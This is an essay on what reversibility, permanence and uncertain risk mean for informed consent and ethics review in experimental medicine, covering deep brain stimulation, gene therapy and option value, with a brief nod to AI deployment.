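# Reversibility, consent and uncertain risk in experimental medicine and AI

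## What a trial participant consents to

In a clinical trial, people take a treatment so that researchers can find out whether it is safe and whether it works. Participants accept some risk for the sake of that knowledge, and they may not get better themselves. In some trials, a participant who fares badly can stop the treatment and its effects fade, but in others the treatment changes the body permanently.

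Suppose a doctor offers a patient two experimental treatments for the same illness, each with a one-in-twenty chance of slurring the patient's speech. The doctor can stop the first treatment at any time, and normal speech then returns. Nobody can stop the second, and any slurring it causes is permanent. It seems obvious that the patient should treat the two offers differently, and so should the ethics committee that decides whether the trial may go ahead, but explaining why is harder.

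Doctors who treat severe brain disorders choose between deep brain stimulation (DBS) and lesioning. DBS uses implanted electrodes whose current a doctor can adjust or switch off, while lesioning destroys a small, chosen piece of brain tissue. Pugh (2019) reports in *No going back?* that supporters of DBS often prefer it because they consider it reversible. Critics reply that some of its effects may not depend on the current.

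### How much anyone knows when a trial begins

The speech example states the odds, but real participants seldom know them. Before a treatment's first-in-human trial, researchers know its risks only from laboratory and animal work. They then give it to larger and larger groups. The phases below come from *Step 3*, a patient guide by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Phase | Participants | Length | What researchers want to learn | Drugs that move on |
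|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | How much of the drug the body tolerates; acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More about safety; how to design phase 3 | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug helps; rarer and longer-term side effects | About 25–30% |
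| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | Safety once the drug is on the market | |

Multiplying the shares in the last column shows that about six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 come through phase 3. The number of participants matters just as much. If a side effect occurs in one person in a thousand, the chance that at least one participant has it is under 8% in a trial of 80 people and about 95% in a trial of 3,000. A harm that takes ten years to appear can go undetected through all of the first three phases. People who join the early phases therefore take on the risk when researchers know least about it.

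Participants in phase 1 trials of cancer drugs have usually been patients with advanced cancer and no standard treatment left. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2023) describes the traditional scheme, in which three patients take the lowest dose and researchers watch them for a set period for serious side effects. If none appear, three more patients take a higher dose, and this repeats until the researchers suspect that the dose is doing harm. The first patients may get too little of the drug to affect their cancer.

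In the speech example, the patient faces risk in the strict sense, because someone knows the probabilities. Participants in early trials mostly face uncertainty, meaning that nobody knows the probabilities and sometimes nobody can even list the possible outcomes. It is debatable how far this uncertainty distinguishes new treatments from standard ones. Buedo, Bianchini and colleagues (2023), in *Bioethics of somatic gene therapy*, reviewed 217 publications on the ethics of treatments that alter a patient's genes. Many argued that the probabilities and outcomes of side effects are hard to define. At least one held that the risks look no different from those of any standard therapy.

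Uncertainty is also separate from permanence. A surgeon may know the odds of a common operation very well, but its effects are still permanent. A new pill may have unknown effects that vanish within a day. The effects of gene therapies tend to be both uncertain and permanent, which is one reason these therapies are a good test of the arguments.

### What makes consent informed

The modern requirement of informed consent goes back to the Nuremberg Code, a response to the cruelty of Nazi experiments. Participants give informed consent when they have the capacity to decide, researchers have told them what matters to the choice, they understand it, and they voluntarily authorise their participation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses seven reasons for requiring it. The simplest is that it protects participants, because people usually guard their own health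 more carefully than an ambitious researcher would. The most influential since the 1970s has been autonomy, the idea that people should govern their own lives by plans they have chosen.

*Disclosure.* The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, last amended October 2024) is doctors' international code for research. It requires researchers to explain in plain language the trial's aims, methods, funding, expected benefits, and possible risks and burdens, and how they will treat or compensate anyone the trial harms. They must also tell people that they may refuse to take part, or withdraw later, without reprisal.

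Doctors cannot disclose every fact, so the law needs a test for which facts they must disclose. One standard requires them to disclose what their profession customarily discloses, another what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and a third what the particular patient would find pertinent. The last two clearly require doctors to say whether a treatment's effects can end, since it is hard to picture a reasonable patient who would not care.

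Researchers cannot disclose what nobody knows, but this does not by itself invalidate consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ethicists accept consent from people who are unaware of side effects that science has not yet discovered, whereas lying about known side effects would violate the consent requirement. When risks are uncertain, researchers must still meet the usual standards of consent, and they must also explain what they do not know. Birko and Zawati (2026), in *More than one and less than many*, reviewed 16 papers on the duties of doctors who run trials in children, early-phase trials or trials of cell and gene therapies, and found nothing in the ethical literature to justify relaxing those standards.

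*Understanding.* Participants often take in less than researchers tell them. A 2015 meta-analysis, *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled the results of many studies. About 76% of participants understood that they were free to withdraw, and 67% understood the risks and side effects, but only 55% could name at least one risk. The margins of error on the last two figures overlap, so the real gap may be smaller. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* surveyed men invited to a trial of surgery against radiotherapy for prostate cancer, a choice with lasting consequences. Over 80% knew what the trial was for, but only 12% answered correctly about the additional risks and discomfort of taking part. The wording of that question may explain the low score, but a 2021 review, *The reality of informed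 consent*, also found that patients had particular trouble understanding risks and side effects.

Philosophers disagree about what such results mean for consent. On one view, a person who misunderstands the trial has not authorised it. On a rival view, the consent stands if the researchers hid nothing and gave the person a fair opportunity to understand. The dispute matters more when a treatment is permanent, because a participant who grasps the facts a month after treatment cannot reverse it by withdrawing.

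Consent must be voluntary, so a threat to make someone worse off unless they agree invalidates it. Many ethics committees also worry about inducements so attractive that they cloud judgment, although philosophers who have examined the idea tend to think this happens less often than committees fear. Consent is harder to assess when a patient has no other treatment left. Lack of alternatives cannot invalidate consent by itself, or a dying patient could never validly accept an unpleasant drug that would save their life. More commonly, a patient whose own doctor is running the trial may fear that refusing will lead to worse care, so the World Medical Association wants someone outside that relationship to ask for consent.

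A participant must have the capacity to weigh the information and reach a decision. A legally authorised representative decides for adults who lack that capacity. Even with the representative's consent, the World Medical Association permits the research only if it is likely to benefit the person or carries minimal risk and burden.

### Taking research for treatment

Some people who know they have joined a trial still believe that its procedures serve their own care. Paul Appelbaum and colleagues named this the therapeutic misconception in 1982, after interviewing psychiatric patients in trials that assigned treatments at random. Many thought they were on the drug that suited them best. Heynemann and colleagues recount that one patient, asked how the trial would allocate treatment, answered "I hope it isn't by chance".

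In a trial, researchers assign treatments at random, conceal who is getting which treatment, fix the doses and order extra scans or biopsies, because otherwise they could not tell what the treatment does. According to *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, some of these procedures might be unethical in routine care, where a doctor should fit the treatment to the patient.

Hoping to benefit from a trial is not in itself a misconception. *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007) describes a workshop that tried to define the misconception. Attendees considered a survey question about whether a study's purpose is only to help the patients in it, only to help future patients, or both. Everyone rejected the first answer, but they could not agree which of the other two was right. They settled on a narrower definition, under which people have the misconception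 if they do not understand that the defining purpose of clinical research is to produce generalisable knowledge, whether or not participants may also benefit.

On that definition, a patient can understand the purpose of a trial and still get the odds wrong, an error ethicists call therapeutic misestimation. In phase 1 cancer trials within a US National Cancer Institute programme, about 12% of patients between 2000 and 2019 showed a favourable response on scans, up from about 4% between 1974 and 1982. In studies of such trials, roughly 0.5% to 0.7% of patients died from the drugs' toxicity. A better scan does not necessarily mean a longer or more comfortable life. How much a misestimate matters depends on the person. Heynemann and colleagues give the example of a professional violinist who badly underestimates the chance that a drug will damage the nerves in her fingertips. Her mistake presumably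 matters less if the nerves recover when she stops taking the drug.

These confusions are common. In the 2015 meta-analysis, about 38% of participants had the therapeutic misconception. Henderson and colleagues cite a survey in which a fifth of oncologists also considered the main purpose of research to be providing state-of-the-art therapy to participants. Someone who mistakes a trial for personal care may also assume that the doctor will undo whatever goes wrong, a dangerous assumption when the treatment is permanent.

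### The committee's separate judgment

A trial needs independent review as well as valid consent. The World Medical Association requires researchers to submit their plan to an ethics committee before they start. The committee must be independent of the researchers and the sponsor, and must include at least one member of the public. It can demand changes and suspend a trial that is under way. In the United States, the FDA also reviews a new drug before trials begin, and can halt or delay a trial if, for example, the application contains too little information about the risks.

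A review committee judges whether researchers may ask people to take a risk for the benefit of others, not whether a person may take one. Its role is therefore consistent with letting competent adults climb dangerous mountains without a committee's approval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research*, most theorists think "whenever individuals consent" is too simple an answer to when researchers may ask this of people. The evidence on how well participants understand trials gives these theorists a practical reason for their view. The World Medical Association similarly holds that responsibility for protecting participants rests with the researchers and never passes to the participants, even after they have consented.

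The association sets two tests for the risks. The importance of the trial's objective must outweigh the risks and burdens to participants, and the researchers must be confident that they have assessed the risks adequately and can manage them. The second test is hard to apply to a first-in-human trial, whose purpose is to discover some of the risks. Researchers therefore have to base much of their confidence on how they will manage surprises, by starting with small doses, watching participants closely, and being ready to stop. Being ready to stop is a weaker safeguard when a single treatment has lifelong effects. If the treatment goes wrong, stopping the trial protects people who have not yet had it but does not end its effects in those who have.

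### Three questions about permanence

There could be several reasons to prefer the treatment that the doctor can stop. Permanence may make the harm itself worse. Forty years of slurred speech is clearly worse than a month of it, but it is less clear whether permanence adds anything beyond the extra time. Permanence may also make consent harder to give, since the patient decides today on behalf of someone who must live with the result decades later. Finally, researchers may owe participants more when they cannot reverse a treatment, perhaps stronger evidence beforehand or lifelong care.

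Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A small scar is permanent but minor, and easy to consent to. The effects of a drug that distorts a patient's judgment for a week may be very hard to imagine in advance, even though they wear off. A participant who foresaw a lasting injury and freely accepted the risk may still have a claim on the researchers for treatment.

People now ask the same questions about artificial intelligence, because developers deploy new systems before anyone can measure all the risks and may be unable to reverse some of the effects. Unlike participants in a well-run trial, many of the people an AI system affects never had the chance to refuse.

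## What "reversible" means

In the example of the two treatments, the slurred speech either ended when the doctor stopped the treatment or never ended, but few real treatments have such clear-cut effects. A doctor can switch off the current in a brain implant, but inserting the electrodes scars a little tissue, and years of stimulation may change how nearby cells connect. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether to call the treatment reversible.

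In his 2019 article on DBS, Jonathan Pugh, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, tried to clarify what "reversible" means. He was replying to Devan Stahl and colleagues, who wanted DBS for psychiatric disorders to have the same legal safeguards as other psychiatric brain surgery. They argued partly that DBS is less reversible than its supporters claim, because inserting the electrodes can destroy tissue.

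### A fact and a preference

According to Pugh, people who defend DBS as reversible make two claims. The descriptive claim is that DBS has reversible effects. The evaluative claim is that, other things equal, those effects make DBS morally preferable to lesioning. The evaluative claim fails if the descriptive claim is false, but the descriptive claim alone doesn't establish which treatment is better. For example, a patient whose tremor has stopped may see little advantage in being able to reverse the treatment if doing so would bring the tremor back.

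The qualifier "other things equal" is important because lesioning and DBS differ in more than reversibility. Lesioning costs less and leaves no hardware in the body that could break or become infected. A doctor could accept both of Pugh's claims and still recommend lesioning to a patient who lives far from a specialist clinic.

Stahl and colleagues attacked only the descriptive claim, and Pugh thinks they attacked an implausibly strong version of it, that DBS is entirely reversible. They showed that DBS has some irreversible effects, but he argues that to undermine the case for DBS, they would also have to show that those effects matter about as much as the irreversible effects of lesioning. His argument seems right, although Stahl and colleagues did not invent the strong version. Pugh himself concedes that advocates of DBS have described it too loosely, and a patient who hears only that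 DBS "is reversible" could easily conclude that all its effects are.

### Temporary effects and controllable ones

Pugh calls a change permanent if the person can never return to the earlier state. Any other change is temporary, which is all he means by "reversibility simpliciter". Such a change can end without anyone doing anything, as a bruise from an injection does.

In *Reversibility, Colds, and Neurosurgery*, a blog post about the article, Pugh imagines someone in bed with a cold whose friend tells them not to worry, because the effects are entirely reversible. The friend is right that the cold will pass, but the patient might reasonably ask for somebody to reverse it now. Nobody can, because the symptoms last until the immune system fights off the infection. The cold therefore lacks what Pugh calls full-blooded reversibility, which requires that someone has some control over whether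 and when the change is in effect.

Doctors can start and stop the effects of the DBS current by switching the device on and off. Inserting the electrodes also has effects, and some of these fade soon after the operation, but doctors can't control when. These fading effects are reversible if the word means "not permanent", but not if it means "controllable". Pugh does not think that either sense is the correct one. A participant might ask about permanence, to learn how long a side effect will last, or about control, to learn whether she can make it stop.

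On Pugh's definition, an effect is either permanent or not, but people can have more or less control over it. Someone who refuses the next dose of a drug still has to wait for the last one to leave the body. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) compares treatments that affect the mind by how quickly doctors can withdraw those effects. The half-lives of psychoactive drugs (the time the body takes to clear half of the drug present) range from a few hours to several weeks. About 3% of a drug remains after five half-lives, so a drug with a half-life of four hours is nearly gone within a day, while one with a half-life of two weeks takes ten weeks. A doctor can switch off DBS at once, though its effects may take up to a few hours to fade.

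Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors use this speed to ask patients with brain implants about future treatment twice, once with the device on and once with it off, to see whether stimulation is influencing the answer. This is feasible only if the effects of stimulation are reversible, and practical only if they reverse soon enough and without disproportionate side effects. The same conditions matter to a trial participant who is doing badly. A drug that takes ten weeks to clear is reversible, but she may have to live with its side effects for most of that time.

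### Single effects and whole procedures

A single effect is either permanent or not, but most procedures have several effects, some permanent and some temporary. Pugh therefore treats a procedure's reversibility as a matter of degree, depending on how many of its effects are reversible and how significant those effects are.

Counting a procedure's irreversible effects is not enough to evaluate it. Even minor surgery leaves a permanent scar, and an amputation leaves a permanently missing limb, but nobody would evaluate the two alike. Pugh suggests that the difference lies mostly in how much each effect harms the person's well-being, though he allows that someone who puts autonomy first might let patients decide how much an effect matters. A small scar on the face may be trivial to one patient and disastrous for an actor. Pugh offers no formula for combining the effects into an overall judgment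 of the procedure, and it is hard to see how one could suit every patient.

Whether even a single effect is reversible depends on what we count as part of it. Suppose a participant slurs her speech for a month and loses her job as a receptionist because of it. Her speech recovers when the doctor stops the treatment, but the job has gone to someone else. The slurring was reversible, but if we also count what it did to her life, part of the effect may well be permanent. Researchers who report that a side effect "resolved" usually mean only that the symptom went away.

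### Stopping a treatment and restoring the patient

Stopping a treatment may not return the patient to their previous condition. Meier and D'Sa point out that switching off the current in DBS removes most of its influence but does not restore the brain tissue to its original state. In an earlier paper, *The Moral Obligation to Prioritize Research Into Deep Brain Stimulation* (2018), Pugh and three colleagues acknowledged that a patient who gives up DBS must either have another operation to remove the device or leave it unused in the body.

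The same gap can exist with drugs. The stimulant methylphenidate acts only briefly, so doctors can withdraw it quickly. But Meier and D'Sa caution that psychoactive drugs may cause lasting brain changes, and that stopping them can cause withdrawal symptoms.

It is also unclear which condition doctors should try to restore. Every treatment leaves one permanent change, which is that the patient has had it. Pugh sets this aside as trivial, though he notes that such facts can limit the states to which a patient can return. For example, if someone with Parkinson's disease switches off a stimulator after ten years, the disease has had ten more years to progress, and they will probably be worse off than before the operation even if the device did no harm. It would be fairer to compare them with how they would have been after ten years without the device, but nobody can observe this directly.

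The current is easy to stop, but stopping it does not return every patient to their condition before surgery. Some end up worse than the progress of the disease would explain. Zrinzo, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring every ethical avenue*, cite evidence that people with obsessive compulsive disorder can have worse mood symptoms after the current stops than they had before surgery. In Parkinson's disease and dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions, stopping the current has occasionally led to a fatal crisis.

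### When the chance to reverse runs out

Zrinzo and colleagues conclude that DBS is reversible in the first few weeks or months, but not after a few months or years. If so, a treatment can start out reversible and become irreversible while the patient is using it.

This could happen because the change itself becomes permanent. Pugh cites a study by Diana Ruge and colleagues of people with movement disorders who had received stimulation for more than four and a half years. Some of the benefit persisted after the stimulation stopped, perhaps because the brain had reorganised itself. An earlier study, in which patients stopped after six months, found no lasting benefit. This does not trouble Pugh, because the lasting effect was good and patients would have had years to change their minds. But patients can use that time only if someone tells them that they may lose the chance to reverse the effect,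 and a patient who is doing well has little reason to stop in time.

A treatment can also stop being reversible because the body comes to depend on it, as in the withdrawal crises. In those crises, the harm comes from the current's effects ending when it stops. Zrinzo and colleagues probably go too far in saying without qualification that DBS is not reversible once this has happened, because their evidence shows only what can happen to some patients. It does support the narrower conclusion that some patients lose any safe way of stopping, and that doctors cannot tell them in advance when this will happen. With a one-time gene therapy, reversibility is not lost gradually, because the last chance to turn back comes just before the patient receives the dose.

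### Who controls the reversal

Full-blooded reversibility requires that someone can control the effect, and who that is matters a lot. Pugh mostly has in mind a patient who can try the treatment, see what it does and decide whether to continue. Zrinzo and colleagues report that an implanted device may instead seem like control by the doctor, though some patients feel that it involves them in ongoing decisions about their care.

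Sometimes someone other than the patient clearly controls whether a treatment is reversed. *Interdisciplinary collaboration to identify and address ethical issues* (Harris and Gilbert, 2024) mentions a participant who had to have a brain stimulator removed against their wishes when a trial ended. It also mentions Second Sight, a company that stopped supporting its Argus II, an implant that gives some blind people limited vision. For these patients, reversibility meant that other people could take away a benefit they wanted to keep. An infection around the hardware or a fault in the device can also end the benefit, without anyone choosing to end it. A permanent treatment protects the patient against all of these losses, but it makes any harms permanent too.

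Patients may also be able to use their control only when the device is on, or only when it is off. Meier and D'Sa imagine a patient called Margaret, whose stimulator prevents epileptic seizures. With the device off, the seizures make it hard for her to retain and weigh the information she needs for a medical decision. She can competently decide to switch it off, but may then be unable to competently decide to switch it back on. Somebody else would then have to decide, preferably following instructions she gave beforehand.

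### Not knowing whether an effect will last

All of these distinctions assume that researchers know how long the effects last. In 2016 Jennifer Mundale, of the University of Central Florida, challenged this assumption in an article on DBS in the Journal of Cognition and Neuroethics. As Pugh reports her argument, there is too little long-term evidence to establish whether the effects of DBS are reversible over long periods, so people should be less confident than they usually are in the descriptive claim that DBS is reversible.

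Stahl and colleagues pointed to damage that researchers had found. Mundale's objection would hold even if researchers had found none, because patients who have used a device for three years cannot show what happens after thirty. Pugh accepts this and makes a more modest claim, that many important effects of DBS depend on the current in the short term. He argues that this short-term dependence matters morally.

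The missing evidence will take a long time to collect. A doctor can show that an effect is reversible by reversing it, but success after six months does not prove that the effect could still be reversed after twenty years. Testing that requires people who stop stimulation after twenty years, and those whom DBS helps have good reason to continue. Permanence is even harder to prove. An effect that has lasted ten years might still end in the eleventh, or a new treatment might end it. When doctors call an effect permanent, they are predicting that nothing will reverse it in the patient's lifetime. That prediction is very safe for a missing limb, but it may be little more than a guess for the effects of a new treatment.

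### A wider definition of "irreversible"

Harris and Gilbert start from the needs of people who have left a trial, in *Need for greater post-trial support for clinical trial participants* (2025). Their interest in the subject began with optogenetics, an experimental treatment for blindness that combines a gene therapy with a device that projects bright images onto the retina. Because they considered it irreversible, they argued in 2012 that even its first-in-human trials should test whether it works as well as whether it is safe. They have since extended the argument to other treatments, including stem cells, and they now define an irreversible treatment as one with at least one of these attributes:

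- It may carry long-term risks of serious harm, possibly appearing after the trial has ended.
- Researchers may be unable to test its safety by giving doses too small to have a therapeutic effect.
- It may need further interventions after the trial to keep it safe or effective.
- The trial lasts so long that participants may go through major changes in their health, mental state or way of life.
- Participants may lose access to future treatments.
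- Taking part may require a change in a participant's existing treatment that leaves their health permanently worse.

Only the last of these explicitly mentions permanence, and it concerns harm caused by the trial, which may not come from the new treatment itself. For example, a participant might have to stop taking her usual medicine to test a pill that wears off overnight, and her disease might advance in the meantime. Losing access to future treatments can also be irreversible, and doctors could easily overlook that loss if they considered only what a treatment does to the body.

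The other attributes can all apply to treatments whose effects end. A contact lens can't be tested at a low dose, but the wearer takes it out every night. The need for further interventions can even be a sign that a treatment is reversible. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin for life because each dose wears off, and DBS needs a working battery for much the same reason. Serious harm that appears late may be permanent, or it may heal.

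These examples are a little unfair to Harris and Gilbert, who are writing about high-risk treatments and would probably not include contact lenses. Their list also suits their purpose, since someone with an implant that nobody will maintain needs help whether or not its effects are permanent. But as a definition of irreversibility, the list covers long-term risk and burden in general, which makes it hard to tell what permanence adds to a risk. If a treatment can count as irreversible because it may cause serious long-term harm, irreversible treatments will tend to look dangerous whether or not permanence adds to the risk. It is clearer to keep the word "irreversible" for effects that nobody can undo, and to describe late harms, dependence on maintenance and lost options separately.

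The table applies the distinctions to five cases. The scar comes from minor surgery, and people take the drug for a short time.

| | Surgical scar | Amputation | Short-acting drug | Implanted brain stimulator | One-time gene therapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the main effect temporary? | No | No | Yes | Yes, for effects that depend on the current | Doctors intend it to last, but it may fade |
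| Can someone start and stop it? | No | No | Yes, with a short wait | Yes, for the same effects | No |
| Does stopping restore the earlier condition? | Nothing to stop | Nothing to stop | Usually, though some changes may remain | Not fully | Nothing to stop |
| When does the chance to reverse run out? | At the operation | At the operation | Rarely, if use is brief | Perhaps after months or years | When the patient receives the dose |
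| Who controls the reversal? | Nobody | Nobody | Mostly the person taking it | Patient, doctors and manufacturer | Nobody |
| How well do doctors know what will last? | Very well | Very well | Well, if the drug is familiar | Well in the short term, poorly after that | Often poorly |
| Does it fit Harris and Gilbert's definition? | Only because nobody can give a small dose of surgery | Yes | Usually not | Yes | Yes |

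The scar shows how far their definition is from the ordinary meaning of the word. It is as permanent as anything in the table, yet the operation that caused it qualifies only on a technicality unrelated to the scar.

The amputation and the gene therapy have similar answers in most rows, but a patient who agrees to an amputation knows what they will permanently lose. A patient who agrees to a new gene therapy knows that nobody can remove it, but may not know which of its effects will last, and the benefit could fade while a side effect stays.

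## Whether permanence makes a risk worse

A permanent harm is worse than a temporary one, other things equal, because it lasts longer. Pugh regards this as straightforwardly true, at least if we consider the harm by itself. If every year of slurred speech is equally bad, a woman who slurs her speech for fifty years is harmed fifty times as much as one who recovers after a year.

Later years may be less bad than earlier ones, however, because people adapt. For *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) surveyed patients who had just had a colostomy or ileostomy, operations that redirect the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. Surgeons might later restore normal bowel function in 41 of the patients, but the change was permanent for the other 30. The patients rated their lives from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). Between one week and six months after they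 left hospital, the average rating rose from 5.57 to 6.89 among the permanent patients. It fell from 5.80 to 5.29 among the others, which could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people may put off adjusting to a condition they expect to end.

Only 33 patients in the study gave usable ratings at both the start and the end. The researchers also left out ratings patients gave after surgeons had reversed their operations, so they compared people with a permanent condition to people still waiting for a temporary one to end. Someone who waits unhappily for a year and then recovers may still be much better off overall than someone who adapts. Suppose a temporary harm lowers a patient's well-being by 3 points for one year, while a permanent harm lowers it by 3 points in the first year and half a point in each of the next forty. The permanent harm adds up to 23 points, compared with 3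 for the temporary one. Adaptation would have to be nearly complete to offset the longer duration. It may also be slower in a first-in-human trial, where nobody can tell participants whether a side effect is permanent.

The argument from duration applies to benefits too. Pugh points out that if a lesion and DBS relieve a patient's symptoms equally well, the lesion's permanent benefit is better because the patient doesn't have to maintain a device. If a treatment is a good bet on balance, doubling the duration of both its good and bad effects makes it a better bet. Duration counts against such a treatment only when the harm outlasts the benefit, as it might with some gene therapies.

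### Counting the same years twice

Suppose an ethics committee rates permanently slurred speech as a grave harm because it would last forty years. If one member then proposes rating it as even worse because it is irreversible, she is counting the forty years twice, since "irreversible" here means only that the slurring will not end.

Many environmental treaties and statutes call for special precautions against irreversible damage. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) considers what "irreversible" means in these laws. If it means that the earlier state is impossible or extremely difficult to restore, he thinks irreversibility is simply "an aspect of seriousness". Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but people take no special precautions against it. Sunstein compares this with the rule American courts follow when someone asks them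 to halt a project before trial. The person must show that the harm would be irreparable, but a trivial harm is not enough, even if it is irreparable.

In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) considers two ways in which irreversibility might matter beyond the size of the harm. One is that some losses are of a different kind from anything that could make up for them. People who object to the extinction of a species mean more than that compensating for it would take a lot of money. Sunstein applies the same thinking to public health questions such as the overuse of antibiotics. A composer who loses her hearing might also say that nothing else in her life could replace it. But even a temporary illness can cause an irreplaceable loss, if it makes a father miss his daughter's wedding, so irreplaceability doesn't clearly separate permanent treatments from temporary ones. Sunstein says that this way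 of thinking does not lead to any particular policy.

His other suggestion is more useful for medicine. An irreversible choice takes away the chance to choose again after learning more, and that chance can be worth something even to a person who never uses it.

### What it is worth to be able to stop

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher considered developments that permanently change the environment. Sunstein recounts their example of a redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to logging. If they preserve it this year, they can still allow logging next year, but if loggers cut it down now, nobody can bring it back. Preserving the forest therefore has an extra benefit when the authorities expect to learn more about its value, because they can still act on what they learn.

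Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently reached a similar result, using the example of a ring road through the public forests around Paris. Planners often replace an uncertain future value with its average and then choose the option that looks best. Henry proved that this leads them to choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

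The gain from being able to choose later is called option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the mathematics with two periods. If a planner develops the land in the first period, it stays developed in the second. If she waits, she learns how much each use of the land is worth before she chooses. Let $P$ be the value of preserved land in the second period and $D$ the value of developed land, both unknown at the start, and let $E$ stand for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Then

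$$\text{option value} = E[\max(P, D)] - \max(E[P],\, E[D]).$$

The first term is what the planner gets on average if she learns the facts and then picks the better use. The second is what she gets on average if she picks the use that looks better on average and keeps to it. The first can never be smaller than the second, because a planner who learns the facts can always ignore them and do what she would have done without them. This is true whether or not she dislikes risk.

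The proof assumes an all-or-nothing choice. When people can choose how much to commit, the prospect of learning more is not always a reason to commit less. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one exception, which arises when people strongly prefer steady benefits over time. A patient either receives a one-time treatment or doesn't, so the proof's assumption fits her choice fairly well.

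Suppose an experimental treatment helps a patient with probability 0.6 and harms her with probability 0.4. Being helped is worth +10 to her and being harmed is worth −12. These numbers cover the rest of her life, so the −12 already includes every year that the harm lasts. Her condition without treatment is worth 0. If the treatment is irreversible, it is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-12) = +1.2.$$

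Now suppose she can stop the treatment when the harm appears, so that the harm costs her only 1. The treatment is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-1) = +5.6.$$

The option to stop is worth the difference, 4.4.

The second treatment is so much better because the patient can end the harm and keep the benefit, not just because the harm ends sooner. Compare a third treatment, whose effects all wear off by themselves after a twelfth of the time. The harm again lowers the treatment's value by 1, but the benefit also shrinks to a twelfth of its size, so the treatment is worth only +0.1, less than the permanent one. In Pugh's terms, the treatment that wears off has reversibility simpliciter, and the one she can stop has full-blooded reversibility.

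So the committee member was right that permanence matters, but she should not have added a penalty to the harm. Both treatments carry the same chance of the same side effect, but giving them the same score would undervalue the one the patient can stop. The committee should credit that treatment with the full 5.6, and then it has no reason to deduct anything further from the permanent one.

### Why the option matters more when nobody knows the odds

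Participants in early trials do not know that their chance of harm is 0.4. The table shows what each treatment is worth at different chances of harm, with everything else unchanged.

| Chance of harm | Permanent treatment | Treatment she can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +5.6 | +7.8 |
| 40% | +1.2 | +5.6 |
| 60% | −3.2 | +3.4 |
| 80% | −7.6 | +1.2 |

The permanent treatment is worth taking only if the chance of harm is below about 45%, while the treatment the patient can stop is worth taking up to about 91%. A patient who doesn't know whether the true chance is 30% or 70% can therefore accept the treatment she can stop, but whether she should accept the permanent one depends on which figure is right.

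She also needs to know less about how bad the harm could be if she can stop the treatment. If the harm were −30 instead of −12, the value of the permanent treatment would fall from +1.2 to −6. The treatment she can stop would still be worth +5.6, as long as she could stop it as early and with as little loss as before. Uncertainty about the size of the harm therefore matters much more when the treatment is permanent.

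These invented numbers make the option's value look large. *Quasi-option value*, an OECD guide for governments that weigh environmental costs and benefits, reports that few researchers have measured option values in practice. One early study of Costa Rican forests found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that it mattered considerably less than valuing the forests correctly. A trial's designers would be wrong to make a treatment slightly more reversible if they could use the same effort to halve its chance of doing harm.

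### The condition the patient returns to

In the example so far, stopping the treatment returned the patient to a tolerable life. Suppose instead that her untreated condition is worth −8, because she is seriously ill. If the treatment harms her and she stops it, she goes back to −8 and also bears the cost of 1, which leaves her at −9. The treatment that she can stop is now worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-9) = +2.4.$$

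The permanent treatment is still worth +1.2, so the option to stop has fallen in value from 4.4 to 1.2.

| | Untreated condition worth 0 | Untreated condition worth −8 |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | −8 |
| Permanent treatment | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Treatment she can stop | +5.6 | +2.4 |
| Value of being able to stop | 4.4 | 1.2 |

The option to stop becomes worthless if her untreated condition is worth −11 or less, because stopping would then leave her no better off than living with the harm. Her untreated condition therefore limits how much she gains from being able to reverse a treatment.

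The seriously ill patient has more reason than the other to accept either treatment, but less reason to care which one she gets. Suppose the permanent treatment leaves no implant to look after, and this adds 2 points to its value, bringing it to 3.2. The patient whose untreated condition is worth 0 should still choose the treatment she can stop, but the seriously ill patient should choose the permanent one. Doctors usually offer the most drastic experimental treatments to people for whom everything else has failed, so a healthy committee member may well value reversibility more than these patients have reason to.

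Pugh discusses a real patient who faced this problem, whose case Leentjens and colleagues first described. DBS for Parkinson's disease made him so manic that he could no longer make competent decisions. The mania went away when the current stopped, but he was then so disabled that he would have to live in a nursing home. With the current on, he could move acceptably but would have to live on a psychiatric ward. While the current was off and he was competent, he chose to have it turned back on. The mania was fully reversible, but he judged that the condition he would return to was worse.

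He still benefited from being able to stop, because he could compare the two lives after experiencing both and make the decision with a clear mind. If a lesion had caused the same mania, he would not have had that choice.

### When being able to stop is worth nothing

Fisher observes that postponing a decision is worthwhile only if the decision-maker will learn something in the meantime and can still act on it. A patient may not meet these conditions even when her doctor can stop the treatment immediately.

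Harm may appear too late for stopping the treatment to help, as when a treatment causes a cancer that doctors first detect ten years later. In the original example, the option to stop was worth 4.4 because every harm appeared in time. It would be worth 2.2 if half of the harms appeared too late, and nothing if all of them did. A patient who hears that a treatment is reversible needs to know how soon its known side effects appear, and that nobody knows how soon any unknown ones would.

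She may also be unable to recognise the harm. If her memory declines slowly, she and her doctor may attribute it to her disease or her age. She may not see a change in her personality as a harm, although her family may notice it. She may also make the opposite mistake, blaming the treatment for an unrelated headache and giving up a benefit worth 10.

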